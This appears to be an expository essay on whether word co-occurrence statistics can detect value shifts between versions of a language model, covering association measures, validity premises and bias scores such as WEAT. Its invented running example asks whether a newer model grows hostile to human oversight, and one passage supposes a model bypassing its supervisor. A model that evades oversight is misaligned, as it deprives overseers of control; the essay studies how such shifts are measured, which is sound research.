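# Whether word co-occurrence measures can detect value shifts in language models

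## From word counts to claims about a model's values

A co-occurrence measure is a score computed from how often two words, or two sets of words, appear near each other in a text. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, developed these measures to study how people use words. Researchers now apply them to the output of language models, usually to argue that a model is biased against some group or that a new version of a model holds different values from the old one. The measures are appealing because anyone who can query a model can collect its text, even if the company keeps the model's internals closed, and counting words takes very little computation.

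*Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) is a clear example of the practice. It generates matched texts about different groups, finds expressions more strongly associated with one group than another, and interprets a stronger association as "evidence of differential model behavior". That conclusion is modest, since producing text is a kind of behaviour. A claim about values goes much further, and most of the difficulty lies in justifying the step from behaviour to values.

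### Two versions, two bodies of text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of this randomness, asking the same question twice usually produces two different answers.

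In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) treat an answer as one draw of a random variable. To estimate its distribution, they fix the task, model, prompt and sampling settings, run the prompt many times in sessions with no memory of earlier runs, and tabulate the answers. Looking at one answer per model does not provide this estimate. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who use language models, one of whom complained that a single output from one model might just as well have come from another. Some outputs can also be much more common than others. When Reif and her colleagues asked for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, most of the characters were named "Elara". Such repetition can distort word counts, because one stock phrase can account for a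 large part of a total.

To compare two versions of a model, a researcher gives both the same prompts under the same settings and collects each version's answers into a body of text, or corpus. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, did this on a large scale for linguistic research. They had models from five companies, ranging from an early GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, generate counterparts to an existing corpus of human English, and obtained an average of about 864,000 tokens of English per model. What such a corpus represents depends on the prompts. Prompts modelled on newspapers and novels will rarely lead a model to mention the supervision of AI systems, while prompts about AI policy will do so constantly, so the two corpora could support quite different conclusions about the same model.

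### Counting words near words

The word under study is the node word. A collocate is a word that appears near it more often than chance predicts, and the window is the stretch of text within which two words count as occurring together. Gries and Durrant, in *Analyzing co-occurrence data*, distinguish windows of a fixed number of words (often four or five on either side), windows made of a unit such as the sentence or paragraph, and co-occurrence by grammatical relation, as between an adjective and its noun. The choice changes the counts, as Baroni and Evert (2010) show in *Unit 4* of their statistics course for linguists, using the passage in which Dickens's Mr. Pickwick chases his hat. With a sentence as the window, "hat" and "over" co-occur once, even though the sentence containing both words says the hat rolls "over and over", because repeats within a sentence do not count.

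A large count alone doesn't mean much either. In the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, "is" appears directly before "to" 260 times. Baroni and Evert point out that both words are so common that randomly shuffling the corpus would also produce the pair about 260 times. Linguists want to know the association between two words, or how much the presence of one raises or lowers the chance of the other, apart from how common either is.

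The following example is invented, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A company replaces version A of an assistant with version B, and a researcher wants to know whether B is more hostile to human oversight than A. She collects 100,000 sentences from each version and draws up a list of negative words, such as "dangerous", "harmful" and "oppressive". In each corpus, 5,000 sentences contain at least one of these words. Her node word is "oversight", in the sense of human supervision of AI systems. It occurs in 400 sentences from version A, 40 of which also contain a negative word, and in 1,200 sentences from version B, 120 of which also contain a negative word.

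Corpus linguists put such data in a 2×2 table, which sorts every sentence by whether it contains the node word and whether it contains the other item. The tables for the two versions are below.

| | With a negative word | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "oversight" present | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| A: "oversight" absent | 4,960 | 94,640 | 99,600 |
| A: all sentences | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
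| B: "oversight" present | 120 | 1,080 | 1,200 |
| B: "oversight" absent | 4,880 | 93,920 | 98,800 |
| B: all sentences | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

If the two items were unrelated, the expected number of sentences containing both would be the row total times the column total, divided by the number of sentences. This is 400 × 5,000 / 100,000 = 20 for A and 60 for B. Each version therefore joins "oversight" to a negative word twice as often as expected by chance.

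The same table can support different conclusions, depending on which figures are reported. Sentences that contain both "oversight" and a negative word have tripled, from 40 to 120. Among sentences with a negative word, the share that mention oversight has also tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. Yet among sentences that mention oversight, the share with a negative word is one in ten in both versions. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first two will draw a conclusion that the third makes doubtful. Statistics that summarise the table also differ. PMI (pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of observed over expected co-occurrence) is identical for A and B, while G², a measure of the evidence against independence that grows with the amount of text, roughly triples. Gries and Durrant mention surveys that cover more than eighty such measures.

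### What a shift in values would be

Calling a model "hostile to oversight" is a claim about its dispositions as well as its sentences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendency to behave in a particular way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction and shutdown. More broadly, a disposition is a model's stable tendency to judge, choose or act in a certain way across situations, and a value shift is a change between two versions of a model in its dispositions to favour, judge or choose. If B is more hostile to oversight than A, B should be more likely to judge proposals for human supervision bad, or to pick the option that escapes supervision, and this should hold in more than one kind of use. These definitions can be used without deciding whether a model has values in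 the sense that a person does.

Some researchers look for such shifts without measuring word co-occurrence. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) studies models as peer reviewers of scientific papers. Under one version of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and its successor Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changes to the prompt and the surrounding software moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. Because the study measures decisions, the claim that judgements changed between versions doesn't depend on a theory of vocabulary. The results leave open why the newer model is stricter and whether it would be strict about anything besides papers.

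Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, stay closer to text. They put 550 value-laden questions on eleven topics to models at successive points in training, sampled five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. A model's value on a topic is, by their definition, its average probability of taking each of the three stances, and drift is the difference between two points in training. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on the synthetic dataset Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. The classifier reads an answer as a whole, so an answer can count as opposed without containing a single word from anybody's negative list. (Two of the team checked 100 of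 the classifications by hand and found 92% agreement.)

Questionnaires are a third route, and they brought the phrase "value shift" into the news. The subtitle of *"Turning right"?* (2025) describes a study of "political value shift" in language models. According to Euronews (2025), the researchers asked each of several ChatGPT models the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test more than 3,000 times. They found a significant rightward tilt in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the answers remained in the "libertarian left" region.

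Thousands of repetitions guard against chance, but they don't establish construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Personality testing provides an example. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a standard inventory in which some items run one way ("I worry about things") and others run the opposite way ("I keep my cool"). An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Across some 21,000 people, average answers to the two kinds of item were strongly negatively correlated, as they should be. Across the models, the correlation was positive, between 0.61 and 0.81 depending on the trait, so models that tended to agree with one kind also tended to agree with the other. Meyer et al. attribute 81–90% of the variation between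 models to a systematic tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of an item's content, rather than to differences in personality, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

A word count has no reverse-keyed items to expose a problem of that kind, which can arise in many ways. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares model generations by output length, sentence length, frequency of disclaimers and use of contractions. If B writes longer sentences than A and the window is the sentence, each window contains more words, so joint counts can rise for word pairs in general without any change of attitude.

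Evaluators of language models often do not examine such questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered some evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Six premises

Validity theorists in the tradition of Michael Kane, who works on educational and psychological testing, treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the instrument that produced it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this account to machine learning and concludes that a more general inference needs stronger conditions and more evidence. A researcher who reports that B's corpus contains 120 sentences with both "oversight" and a negative word needs little beyond a correct count. To conclude from a higher score that B has become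 more hostile to oversight, she needs all of the following.

1. The score moved because the association between "oversight" and the negative words moved, and not because some of the words became more frequent.
2. It moved by more than resampling one unchanged model would produce.
3. The result survives other reasonable choices of words.
4. The result survives other prompts and settings.
5. The new wording expresses a changed attitude.
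6. Such an attitude in text goes with what the model decides.

The invented data cast doubt on the first premise, since "oversight" tripled in frequency while its association with negative words, on the most natural reading, did not change. If B had 180 joint sentences instead of 120, 15% of its sentences about oversight would contain a negative word, up from 10%. The association would then have changed, and the second premise would depend on whether another 100,000 sentences from A would give 10% again or, say, 13%. To check this, Kaplan proposes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so that any difference between them is error.

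Even if the increase passes, it may depend on the researcher's choices. She could have chosen "supervision" or "human control" as her node word instead of "oversight", which can also mean a careless omission and so attract negative words for unrelated reasons. She could have left "risk" off the negative list, because sober writing about AI safety can hardly avoid it. She could also have asked about hospitals instead of AI laboratories. The third and fourth premises are that choices like these do not decide the outcome.

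At the fifth premise, more data of the same kind no longer helps, because the words that occur near a term can indicate its meaning without showing what the writer favours. "Without oversight these systems are dangerous" contains the node word and a negative word, but it argues for oversight. The field's founding idea, in the linguist J. R. Firth's phrase, is that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Gries and Durrant quote a more exact version from Zellig Harris, for whom differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution. Both are claims about what words mean, and a claim about what a writer favours does not follow from them. Baroni and Evert call collocations an epiphenomenon of many different linguistic causes. Their collocates for "bucket" include "water" (a fact of life), "spade" (a cultural stereotype), "kick" (partly an idiom, and not evidence of dislike)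 and "Rhino" (from the name of a rock band).

The sixth premise links what a model writes to what it does. A model might write more warmly about oversight than its predecessor, yet more often bypass its supervisor when a task gives it the chance. The opposite is also possible. If text and decisions don't match, a finding that holds up through the fifth premise still describes the attitude readers will meet in B's answers, but it doesn't predict what B will do.

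Good evidence for one premise cannot make up for the lack of it elsewhere. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Kane's principle that a chain of reasoning "is only as strong as its weakest link". Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance, granting those before it, should give all six together about 26%. This figure applies only to this argument, and hostility to oversight might have grown even if one of the premises is false. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* adds that Kane's principle assumes the inferences form a chain. In AI evaluation, different teams commonly produce the pieces in separate studies and somebody assembles them later, so whether the conclusions form a chain has to be established separately. A null test on version A at one sampling setting, a word list checked on newspaper text, and a study linking attitudes to decisions in another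 company's model could each be sound without together forming an argument about B.

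## Association and frequency in collocation statistics

In the invented example, PMI did not change when version B replaced version A, but G² roughly tripled. Corpus linguists call both of them association measures, so a researcher could report no change or a large change depending on which one she used. The first premise depends on distinguishing a change in association from a change in word frequency. Linguists have argued for more than thirty years about which measures separate the two. They were thinking of dictionaries and language learners, but most of the argument also applies to text from models.

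### The formulas

In the 2×2 table, a is the number of windows that contain both the node word and the collocate, b the number with only the node word, c the number with only the collocate, and d the number with neither. The expected frequency of the pair is E = (a + b)(a + c) / N, where N = a + b + c + d.

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | log₂(a / E) | a high ratio of observed to expected, however little text stands behind it |
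| t-score | (a − E) / √a | many joint occurrences |
| G² | 2 × the sum over all four cells of observed × ln(observed / expected) | strong evidence against independence, so much text as well as strong association |
| logDice | 14 + log₂(2a / ((a + b) + (a + c))) | two words that spend a large share of their occurrences together |
| ΔP, node to collocate | a / (a + b) − c / (c + d) | a node word that makes the collocate more likely |
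| ΔP, collocate to node | a / (a + c) − b / (b + d) | a collocate that makes the node word more likely |
| Log odds ratio | ln(ad / bc) | a collocate with higher odds near the node word than elsewhere |

Gries and Durrant calculate most of these measures for the verb "regard" and the pattern "regard X as Y". In a corpus of British English, 80 of the 99 uses of "regard" have that pattern, compared with 0.49 expected by chance. The combination is therefore about 160 times as frequent as expected, which gives a PMI of log₂(80 / 0.49), or 7.35 bits. The t-score is 8.89, G² is 762 and the log odds ratio is 6.86.

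When a pair's expected frequency is tiny, as it is for most pairs of content words, subtracting it barely changes the t-score, which is then close to a / √a, or √a. For "regard", the square root of 80 is 8.94 and the t-score is 8.89. The t-score of such a pair therefore adds little information beyond its joint frequency.

Of these measures, only the log odds ratio stays the same when a whole row or column of the table is multiplied by any positive number, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of ad / bc and cancels. If a topic becomes three times as common and nothing else about it changes, its row triples but the odds ratio does not change.

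### From mutual information to eighty measures

Linguists borrowed PMI from information theory. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed it as a cheap substitute for asking thousands of people which word comes to mind after "doctor". They counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words. In 15 million words of Associated Press news, "doctors" followed by "nurses" scored 10.7, while "a" followed by "doctors" scored only 0.95, even though the second pair was more frequent. This suits dictionary writers, because raw counts would fill every entry with "a" and "the".

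The score becomes unstable when counts are very small, so Church and Hanks ignored every pair that occurred five times or fewer, a threshold they called "simple but arbitrary". They also offered "a very rough rule of thumb" that pairs scoring above 3 tended to be interesting. Many later researchers adopted 3 as a cut-off and forgot that it was only a rough guide.

Ted Dunning thought that small counts needed a better treatment than a cut-off, because most words are rare. In *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (1993), he estimated that words with a frequency below one in 50,000 make up 20–30% of ordinary news-wire text. The tests then in use, such as Pearson's chi-squared, assume that counts follow a normal distribution, which is not true for rare events. If a word is expected to occur 0.01 times in a sample of 100 words, the normal approximation overstates the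 significance of seeing it even once by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰.

G² does not rely on that approximation in the same way. Dunning compared it with chi-squared on pairs of adjacent words in 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank. Pairs that occurred only once filled the top of the chi-squared list, including one with a misspelling ("sees posibilities"). G² ranked "the swiss" first, with 110 occurrences, followed by "can be" and "previous year". This improvement explains why G² spread so quickly.

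G² measures the strength of the evidence for an association, but people soon read it as the strength of the association itself. Dunning had partly encouraged this reading. He remarked that nobody was really testing whether two words are independent, since everyone knows that words in text generally aren't, and that he wanted the statistic only to highlight strongly associated pairs. This reading may be harmless for ranking pairs within one corpus. Eleven years after Dunning's paper, Robert Moore at Microsoft Research reported that G² was widely used to measure association strength and that this use was still controversial. His paper, *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* (2004), compared G² with an exact test on translated word pairs.

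The linguist Michael Stubbs made a similar complaint about the t-score earlier, in 1995. He wrote that it takes into account mainly, and in some cases only, how often node and collocate occur together, which is also what the √a result shows.

By then new measures were appearing faster than researchers could compare them. Evert (2005), in *The Statistics of Word Cooccurrences*, complained that the field lacked a standard reference for their definitions and supplied one that defines each measure by an equation in terms of observed and expected frequencies. Later surveys by Evert and Pavel Pecina covered more than eighty measures. Baroni and Evert (2010), in *Collocation Extraction with Statistical Association Measures*, separate measures of significance, such as chi-squared and G², from measures of effect size, such as PMI, Dice and the log odds ratio. Significance grows with sample size, whereas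 an effect size estimates a property of the language, so more text should make the estimate more accurate but not larger.

Symmetric measures all ignore the direction of an association. Someone who sees "according" can guess that "to" comes next, but someone who sees "to" is unlikely to guess that "according" came before it. In "of course", the second word predicts the first, and in "Sinn Fein", each word predicts the other. For this reason, Gries (2013), in *50-something years of work on collocations*, argued for ΔP, a measure from research on associative learning that has a separate value for each direction. For "regard", knowing the verb raises the probability of the pattern by 0.80, whereas knowing the pattern raises the probability of the verb by only 0.12. In a comparison of two models, the direction determines whether the score describes what a model writes about oversight or how much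 of its negative writing is about oversight.

### Gries's test of the measures

In *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?* (2022), Stefan Gries, a corpus linguist at Santa Barbara, asks what the popular measures respond to. He starts from the premise that a valid measure should respond to what it is meant to measure and to little else, and argues that he and his colleagues had neglected the second requirement.

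His simplest demonstration, which needs no corpus, multiplies every cell by ten in a table with a = 50, b = 350, c = 950 and d = 9,998,650. The word still occurs in the construction once for every seven times it occurs outside it, so the association has not changed. G² rises from 622 to 6,222, while the log odds ratio goes from 7.324 to 7.316. That small difference comes only from the 0.5 he adds to each cell to avoid dividing by zero.

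The second demonstration looks for words typical of Hillary Clinton by comparing her campaign speeches with Donald Trump's. Linguists call this association between a word and a corpus keyness, and it uses the same kind of table as association between two words. The string "hillaryclinton", from her campaign's web address, occurs 26 times in her speeches and never in his. "About" occurs 579 times in her speeches and 1,386 times in his, which contain nearly four times as much text. "Hillaryclinton" and "about" have almost the same G² values (81.6 and 81.7), but their odds ratios are about 201.5 and 1.6.

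It's hard to think of a sense in which these two words are equally typical of Clinton. "About" scores highly because it is so common that even a modest difference in rate, roughly 4.9 per thousand words against 3.1, is overwhelming evidence that the rates differ. The odds ratio of 201.5 also has a problem. One cell in the table is zero, so the ratio calculated from the raw counts is infinite, and Gries got a finite value by adding 0.5 to each cell. Adding 0.1 instead would have given about 992. We can trust that the ratio is large, but not its exact value.

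Gries then examined real collocations, collecting every noun that directly follows "fast" in the British National Corpus (just under 100 million words) and calculating G², the log odds ratio and the joint frequency for each. In fitted curves, joint frequency (on a log scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in G², and the log odds ratio accounted for 5.5%. The results were similar for "quick", "rapid" and "swift", with frequency explaining between 93% and 98%. The nouns "sealynx", "chargers" and "roads" all have G² scores between 42 and 46 as collocates of "fast", although "sealynx" is a rare word with the highest odds ratio of all and "roads" is an ordinary noun that sometimes follows "fast".

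The t-score did even worse than G². PMI did well. Across the four adjectives, it hardly varied with joint frequency and was almost interchangeable with the log odds ratio. The plain Dice score followed frequency more than association, while the logarithmic Dice score did the opposite.

The multiplication by ten matters more than the curves for comparing two versions of a model. The curves describe hundreds of different pairs in one corpus, where joint frequency varies enormously. A researcher who tracks "oversight" from A to B has one pair in two corpora, and she needs to know whether the score would stay the same if only the amount of text or the popularity of the topic had changed. Gries and Durrant had already concluded that, if multiplying the whole table changes a score, nobody can meaningfully compare its values across corpora of different sizes.

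### Jeaco's reply and the frequency of the collocate

Jeaco (2023), in *How can we communicate (visually) what we (usually) mean by collocation*, replied that another frequency parameter strongly influences both the log odds ratio and a new measure that Gries had designed to be free of frequency. He also doubted that the cautions apply to many kinds of corpus research.

One such parameter is c, the collocate's frequency away from the node word. When the node word is fixed and the corpus is large, b and d barely vary from one collocate to the next, so ranking by ad / bc is close to ranking by a / c, the collocate's uses near the node divided by its uses everywhere else. A word that rarely occurs away from the node word, like "sealynx", therefore rises to the top. Gries showed that the log odds ratio is nearly independent of *joint* frequency, which is a different quantity from c.

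I don't think this refutes Gries, since a collocate's uses elsewhere are part of what association means.

The log odds ratio can differ between two versions of a model even when both use negative words about oversight equally often. Suppose versions A and B each use a negative word in one in ten of their sentences about oversight, but B uses negative words half as often as A on every other subject. The log odds ratio would rise from about 0.75 for A to about 1.47 for B.

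PMI also varies with word frequency when the odds ratio is fixed. In *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, Williams (2022) holds the odds ratio at 16 and makes both events rarer. PMI is 0.68 bits when each event occurs in half of all cases, 2.29 bits when each occurs in one case in ten, and 3.96 bits when each occurs in one in a thousand. PMI is lower for common words because their rate has less room to rise. A collocate that already occurs in half of all windows can at most double its rate near the node word, so its PMI can never exceed 1 bit, however strong the association.

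The last of those values also explains why Gries found PMI and the log odds ratio almost interchangeable. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, and PMI approaches 4 as the words get rarer. Individual nouns in a corpus of 100 million words are rare enough for the two measures to agree. But words from a long list of negative words may appear in a fifth of all sentences, and the measures can then differ.

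### Rare words

Williams's calculation uses exact probabilities. With real counts, PMI is also noisy for rare words. Two words that occur once each, side by side, get a PMI of log₂ N, the highest score the corpus allows. In Dunning's bank text, "sees posibilities" would score about 15 bits and "the swiss" 2.6. Gries gives a less extreme case from the British National Corpus, where "quick advance" occurs once and scores 3.37, above the traditional cut-off of 3, while "quick time" occurs 19 times and scores 2.21.

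In the oversight example, suppose the researcher also looks at "kill switch", which occurs in only four of A's sentences, and its true chance of appearing with a negative word is 10%, twice the general rate. The true PMI is then 1 bit, and the expected frequency is 0.2 sentences. If the four sentences are independent draws (sentences from a single answer are not), there is a 66% chance that none of them contains a negative word, which makes PMI minus infinity. There is a 29% chance that one does, which gives 2.3 bits, and a 5% chance that two or more do, which gives at least 3.3. No possible count gives the correct value of 1 bit, and since software usually drops pairs with a count of zero, the researcher would see only the overestimates.

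The crudest of the three remedies in use is Church and Hanks's minimum count, which at least removes the worst cases. *Statistical significance for measures of collocation strength* describes a simulation that gives confidence limits for any measure based on the 2×2 table, using PMI as the example.

The limits in *Statistical significance for measures of collocation strength* (2020) would show at once that four sentences are too few to support a score. Williams describes shrinkage, in which a statistical model moves scores based on small counts towards zero, on the assumption that most pairs have no real association. Drug-safety researchers use it when they search millions of reports for side effects. None of these methods helps much if the term of interest is rare in the corpus. The researcher then needs prompts that make the models write about it more often.

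### Separate numbers, and the case for mixed ones

Gries (2019), in *15 years of collostructions*, proposes keeping frequency, association, direction of association and dispersion separate instead of combining them in one number. Dispersion is how evenly a word or a pair is spread over the parts of a corpus. An early study of his had found, surprisingly, that "fold" and "process" were strongly attracted to the English imperative, but both results came from a single file out of 500. Similarly, in a corpus of model answers, one prompt about a badly run laboratory could supply most of the sentences that join "oversight" to a negative word. Reporting how many prompts and how many answers contain the pair would reveal this.

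A drawback of reporting frequency and association separately is that the two measures can rank words differently. "See" occurs more often than "regard" in the "as" pattern (111 times versus 80), but "regard" is more strongly associated with it (a log odds ratio of 6.86 versus 2.64). According to Gries, which verb is more typical of the pattern depends on the purpose of the study.

Dictionary work is the best case for a measure that mixes frequency and association. A lexicographer has room for only a few collocates and wants pairs that are both strongly associated and common enough for a reader to meet. A list ranked by association alone doesn't meet both needs. *Association measures*, a comparison at English-Corpora.org, criticizes PMI for returning words that are too specific and too rare, such as "five-hundred-meter" for "telescope". The logDice score, which Pavel Rychlý introduced in 2008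 as a "lexicographer-friendly" measure, gives such words less of an advantage. Gries accepts that mixing frequency and association is useful when the aim is a single ranked list.

Tests of the measures support this, though each test favours measures that resemble its own criterion. *Using Fisher's Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021) uses a significance test as its standard and finds a simple form of log-likelihood extremely effective. A study by Philip Durrant, summarised by Gries and Durrant, instead used learners' knowledge of English collocations. Joint frequency and the t-score predicted that knowledge much better than PMI did, presumably because learners pick up what they hear often. In an American corpus, the two measures' correlations with learners' knowledge were 0.24 to 0.27.

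None of this helps a researcher comparing two models, who needs to know whether a pair is listed because of its frequency or its association. A lexicographer can ignore this distinction because she can read down her list and strike out the bad entries.

### Which measures can satisfy the first premise

The table below applies the formulas to versions A and B and adds an invented version C. C writes about oversight as rarely as A does, but across all subjects it uses negative words in 20,000 sentences, compared with 5,000 for A. I chose C's joint count so that its odds ratio is almost the same as A's.

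| | A | B: "oversight" three times as frequent | C: negative words four times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint sentences | 40 | 120 | 138 |
| Expected joint sentences | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| t-score | 3.16 | 5.48 | 4.94 |
| G² | 16.6 | 50.3 | 45.9 |
| logDice | 7.92 | 9.31 | 7.79 |
| ΔP, negative word to "oversight" | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| ΔP, "oversight" to negative word | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.146 |
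| PMI (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Log odds ratio | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The raw count, the t-score, G² and logDice all fail on version B. They rise because B writes about oversight more often, which is the explanation that the first premise has to exclude. The failure of logDice is easy to overlook because logDice doesn't depend on corpus size, so multiplying every count by ten leaves it unchanged. ΔP is also unchanged by that multiplication, but on version B it triples when measured from negative words to "oversight".

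PMI, the log odds ratio and ΔP from "oversight" to negative words all stay still, or nearly so. (The log odds ratio creeps up by 0.01 because the total number of negative sentences is the same in both versions, so slightly fewer are left for other subjects.)

Version C is harder to interpret. In version A, 10% of the sentences about oversight contain a negative word, against 5% of other sentences. In version C, the figures are 34.5% and 20%. The difference between the two rates is larger in C, so ΔP nearly triples, but their ratio is smaller, so PMI falls. The odds ratio is the same in both versions. Williams cites a 1963 argument by the statistician A. W. F. Edwards that measures of association must be functions of the odds ratio. The odds ratio does not depend on the row and column totals, which is a good reason to prefer it here. But whether the association changed depends on how one chooses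 to define "association", and a researcher who chose differences or ratios would not have made an arithmetic mistake.

The problem disappears if the general rate of negative words holds steady. In the earlier variant of B, with 180 joint sentences, the rate near "oversight" rises to 15% while the rate elsewhere stays at about 5%, and all three measures rise: PMI to 1.58, the log odds ratio to 1.24 and ΔP to 0.10. G² also rises, to about 172, but ten times as much text would raise version A's G² to 166 with no change in the rates.

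So the log odds ratio is the best single score for the first premise, provided that the counts are not tiny and the two percentages behind it appear next to it. The percentages show whether the score changed because of what the model writes about oversight or because of what it writes about everything else. Statistics alone won't determine how large a change should count. In the thread *question as to MI and t score* on a mailing list for corpus linguists, Evert asked what it would mean for two collocations to differ in strength by at most "1.7", and judged that question about as hard as the mathematics of estimating the difference.

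## Association scores for language models and their frequency errors

Few researchers who study language models use the linguists' form of the log odds ratio. Their scores come mostly from work on social bias, which studies the words "she" and "he", or names common in one ethnic group. In that work, "association" can mean three different things. Some scores count words in text that a model has generated. Others compare word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. In a newer test, which needs no corpus, researchers ask the model to pair words from two lists. Results from one kind of score don't apply to another, and word frequency affects each kind in a different way.

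### Counts in generated text

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, introduced a score that later work has often copied. They trained small neural language models on news and Wikipedia text, had them generate new text, and gave every word w the score

log( P(w | f) / P(w | m) ),

where f is a list of female words such as "she" and "woman" and m is the matching male list. A positive score means that w occurs more often near female words. They tried a window of ten words on either side, with equal weights, and an unlimited window in which a neighbour's weight shrinks by 5% with every word of distance.

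P(w | f) should be the probability of finding w near a female word, but the printed formula takes w's share of all the words near female words and divides it by the share of female words in the corpus. A word unrelated to gender has the same share near female words as near male ones, so those shares cancel and its score is the logarithm of the number of male words divided by the number of female words. This is zero only if the text contains equal numbers of both, and Bordia and Bowman note that one of their corpora, the Penn Treebank, has more male words. If their code follows the formula, neutral words in that corpus would score as female. Adding a constant to every score would not change the slope of their regression of scores in generated text on scores in training text, but it could change their average absolute score.

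Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, used two versions of the score. The raw version averages |log( c(w, m) / c(w, f) )| over all gender-neutral words, where c(w, m) and c(w, f) are the number of times w occurs near a male word and near a female word. The normalised version first divides each count by the number of mentions of that gender in the text. They also report the ratio of male to female words, because they regard mentioning one gender more often as a form of bias in itself.

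Their results show that normalising the score can change whether a treatment appears to reduce bias. Text from their baseline model had 1.415 male words for every female word, and Bordia and Bowman's method for reducing bias lowered the ratio to 1.028. The raw score fell from 0.531 to 0.381, but the normalised score rose from 0.282 to 0.329. In the baseline text, the imbalance alone gives a neutral word a raw score of log 1.415, or 0.35. Evening out the pronouns removes that amount without changing what the model writes about women or men.

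Taking absolute values causes another problem, because chance differences in opposite directions no longer cancel. Qian and her colleagues dropped words that occurred 20 times or fewer near gendered words. But in text that mentions both genders equally, a neutral word with 21 such occurrences still scores about 0.35 on average by chance, so a text with more rare words will look more biased.

HELM, a benchmark suite that Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, uses the whole answer as its window. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for two of its scores. To measure "stereotypical associations" for "nurse", a researcher takes every answer containing "nurse", counts the female words and the male words, turns the two totals into shares, and measures how far they are from a reference such as an even split. The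 other score, "demographic representation", does the same for all answers, including those that don't mention nurses. If a model writes two male words for every female word on every subject, an unrelated word will show a split of 67 to 33, which looks like a stereotype when the reference is an even split. Using the demographic representation shares as the reference would remove this error.

OpenAI's 2020 analysis of GPT-3 and Google's later analysis of GLaM only listed words. For GLaM, the researchers had the model continue prompts such as "She was very" 800 times each, kept the adjectives and adverbs, and ranked them by frequency. "Pretty" came first for "she" and was not in the top ten for "he". Because every term gets the same number of continuations, differences in how often the model mentions each group can't affect the comparison. However, a ranked list doesn't show how large a difference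 is or whether another 800 continuations would produce the same ranking.

### Word vectors

An algorithm such as Word2Vec or GloVe uses a corpus to give each word a vector, usually a few hundred numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

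The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017, compares four lists of words. In one of their tests, the lists are European-American names, African-American names, pleasant words and unpleasant words. For each name, the researcher calculates

s(name) = mean cosine with the pleasant words − mean cosine with the unpleasant words.

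The effect size is the mean of s over the first list of names minus its mean over the second, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of s over all the names. Another WEAT compares flowers with insects, so not every WEAT concerns prejudice.

The similarity of two word vectors depends only indirectly on how often the words occur together. "Doctor" and "physician" can have very similar vectors even if no sentence contains both, because both occur near "patient" and "hospital". This helps when data are sparse, but it also means that a researcher can't list the sentences responsible for a WEAT score, as she could for a co-occurrence count.

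WEAT also needs a model's vectors, and Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* that the internal representations of most large models, especially closed ones, are not available. A researcher could instead train new vectors on text that a closed model produces. WEAT would then measure the generated text, just as it measures newspapers or tweets when social scientists apply it to them.

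### The LLM Word Association Test

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of access by adapting the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. In the original test, people sort words with two keys, and psychologists infer associations from their speed. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues looked at which words it paired.

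The prompt gives the model two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words drawn equally from two sets, such as words about weddings and words about offices. It asks the model to write one of the labels after each word. If N(Julia, wedding) is the number of wedding words that the model gives to Julia, the score is

N(Julia, wedding) / N(Julia, all) + N(Ben, office) / N(Ben, all) − 1.

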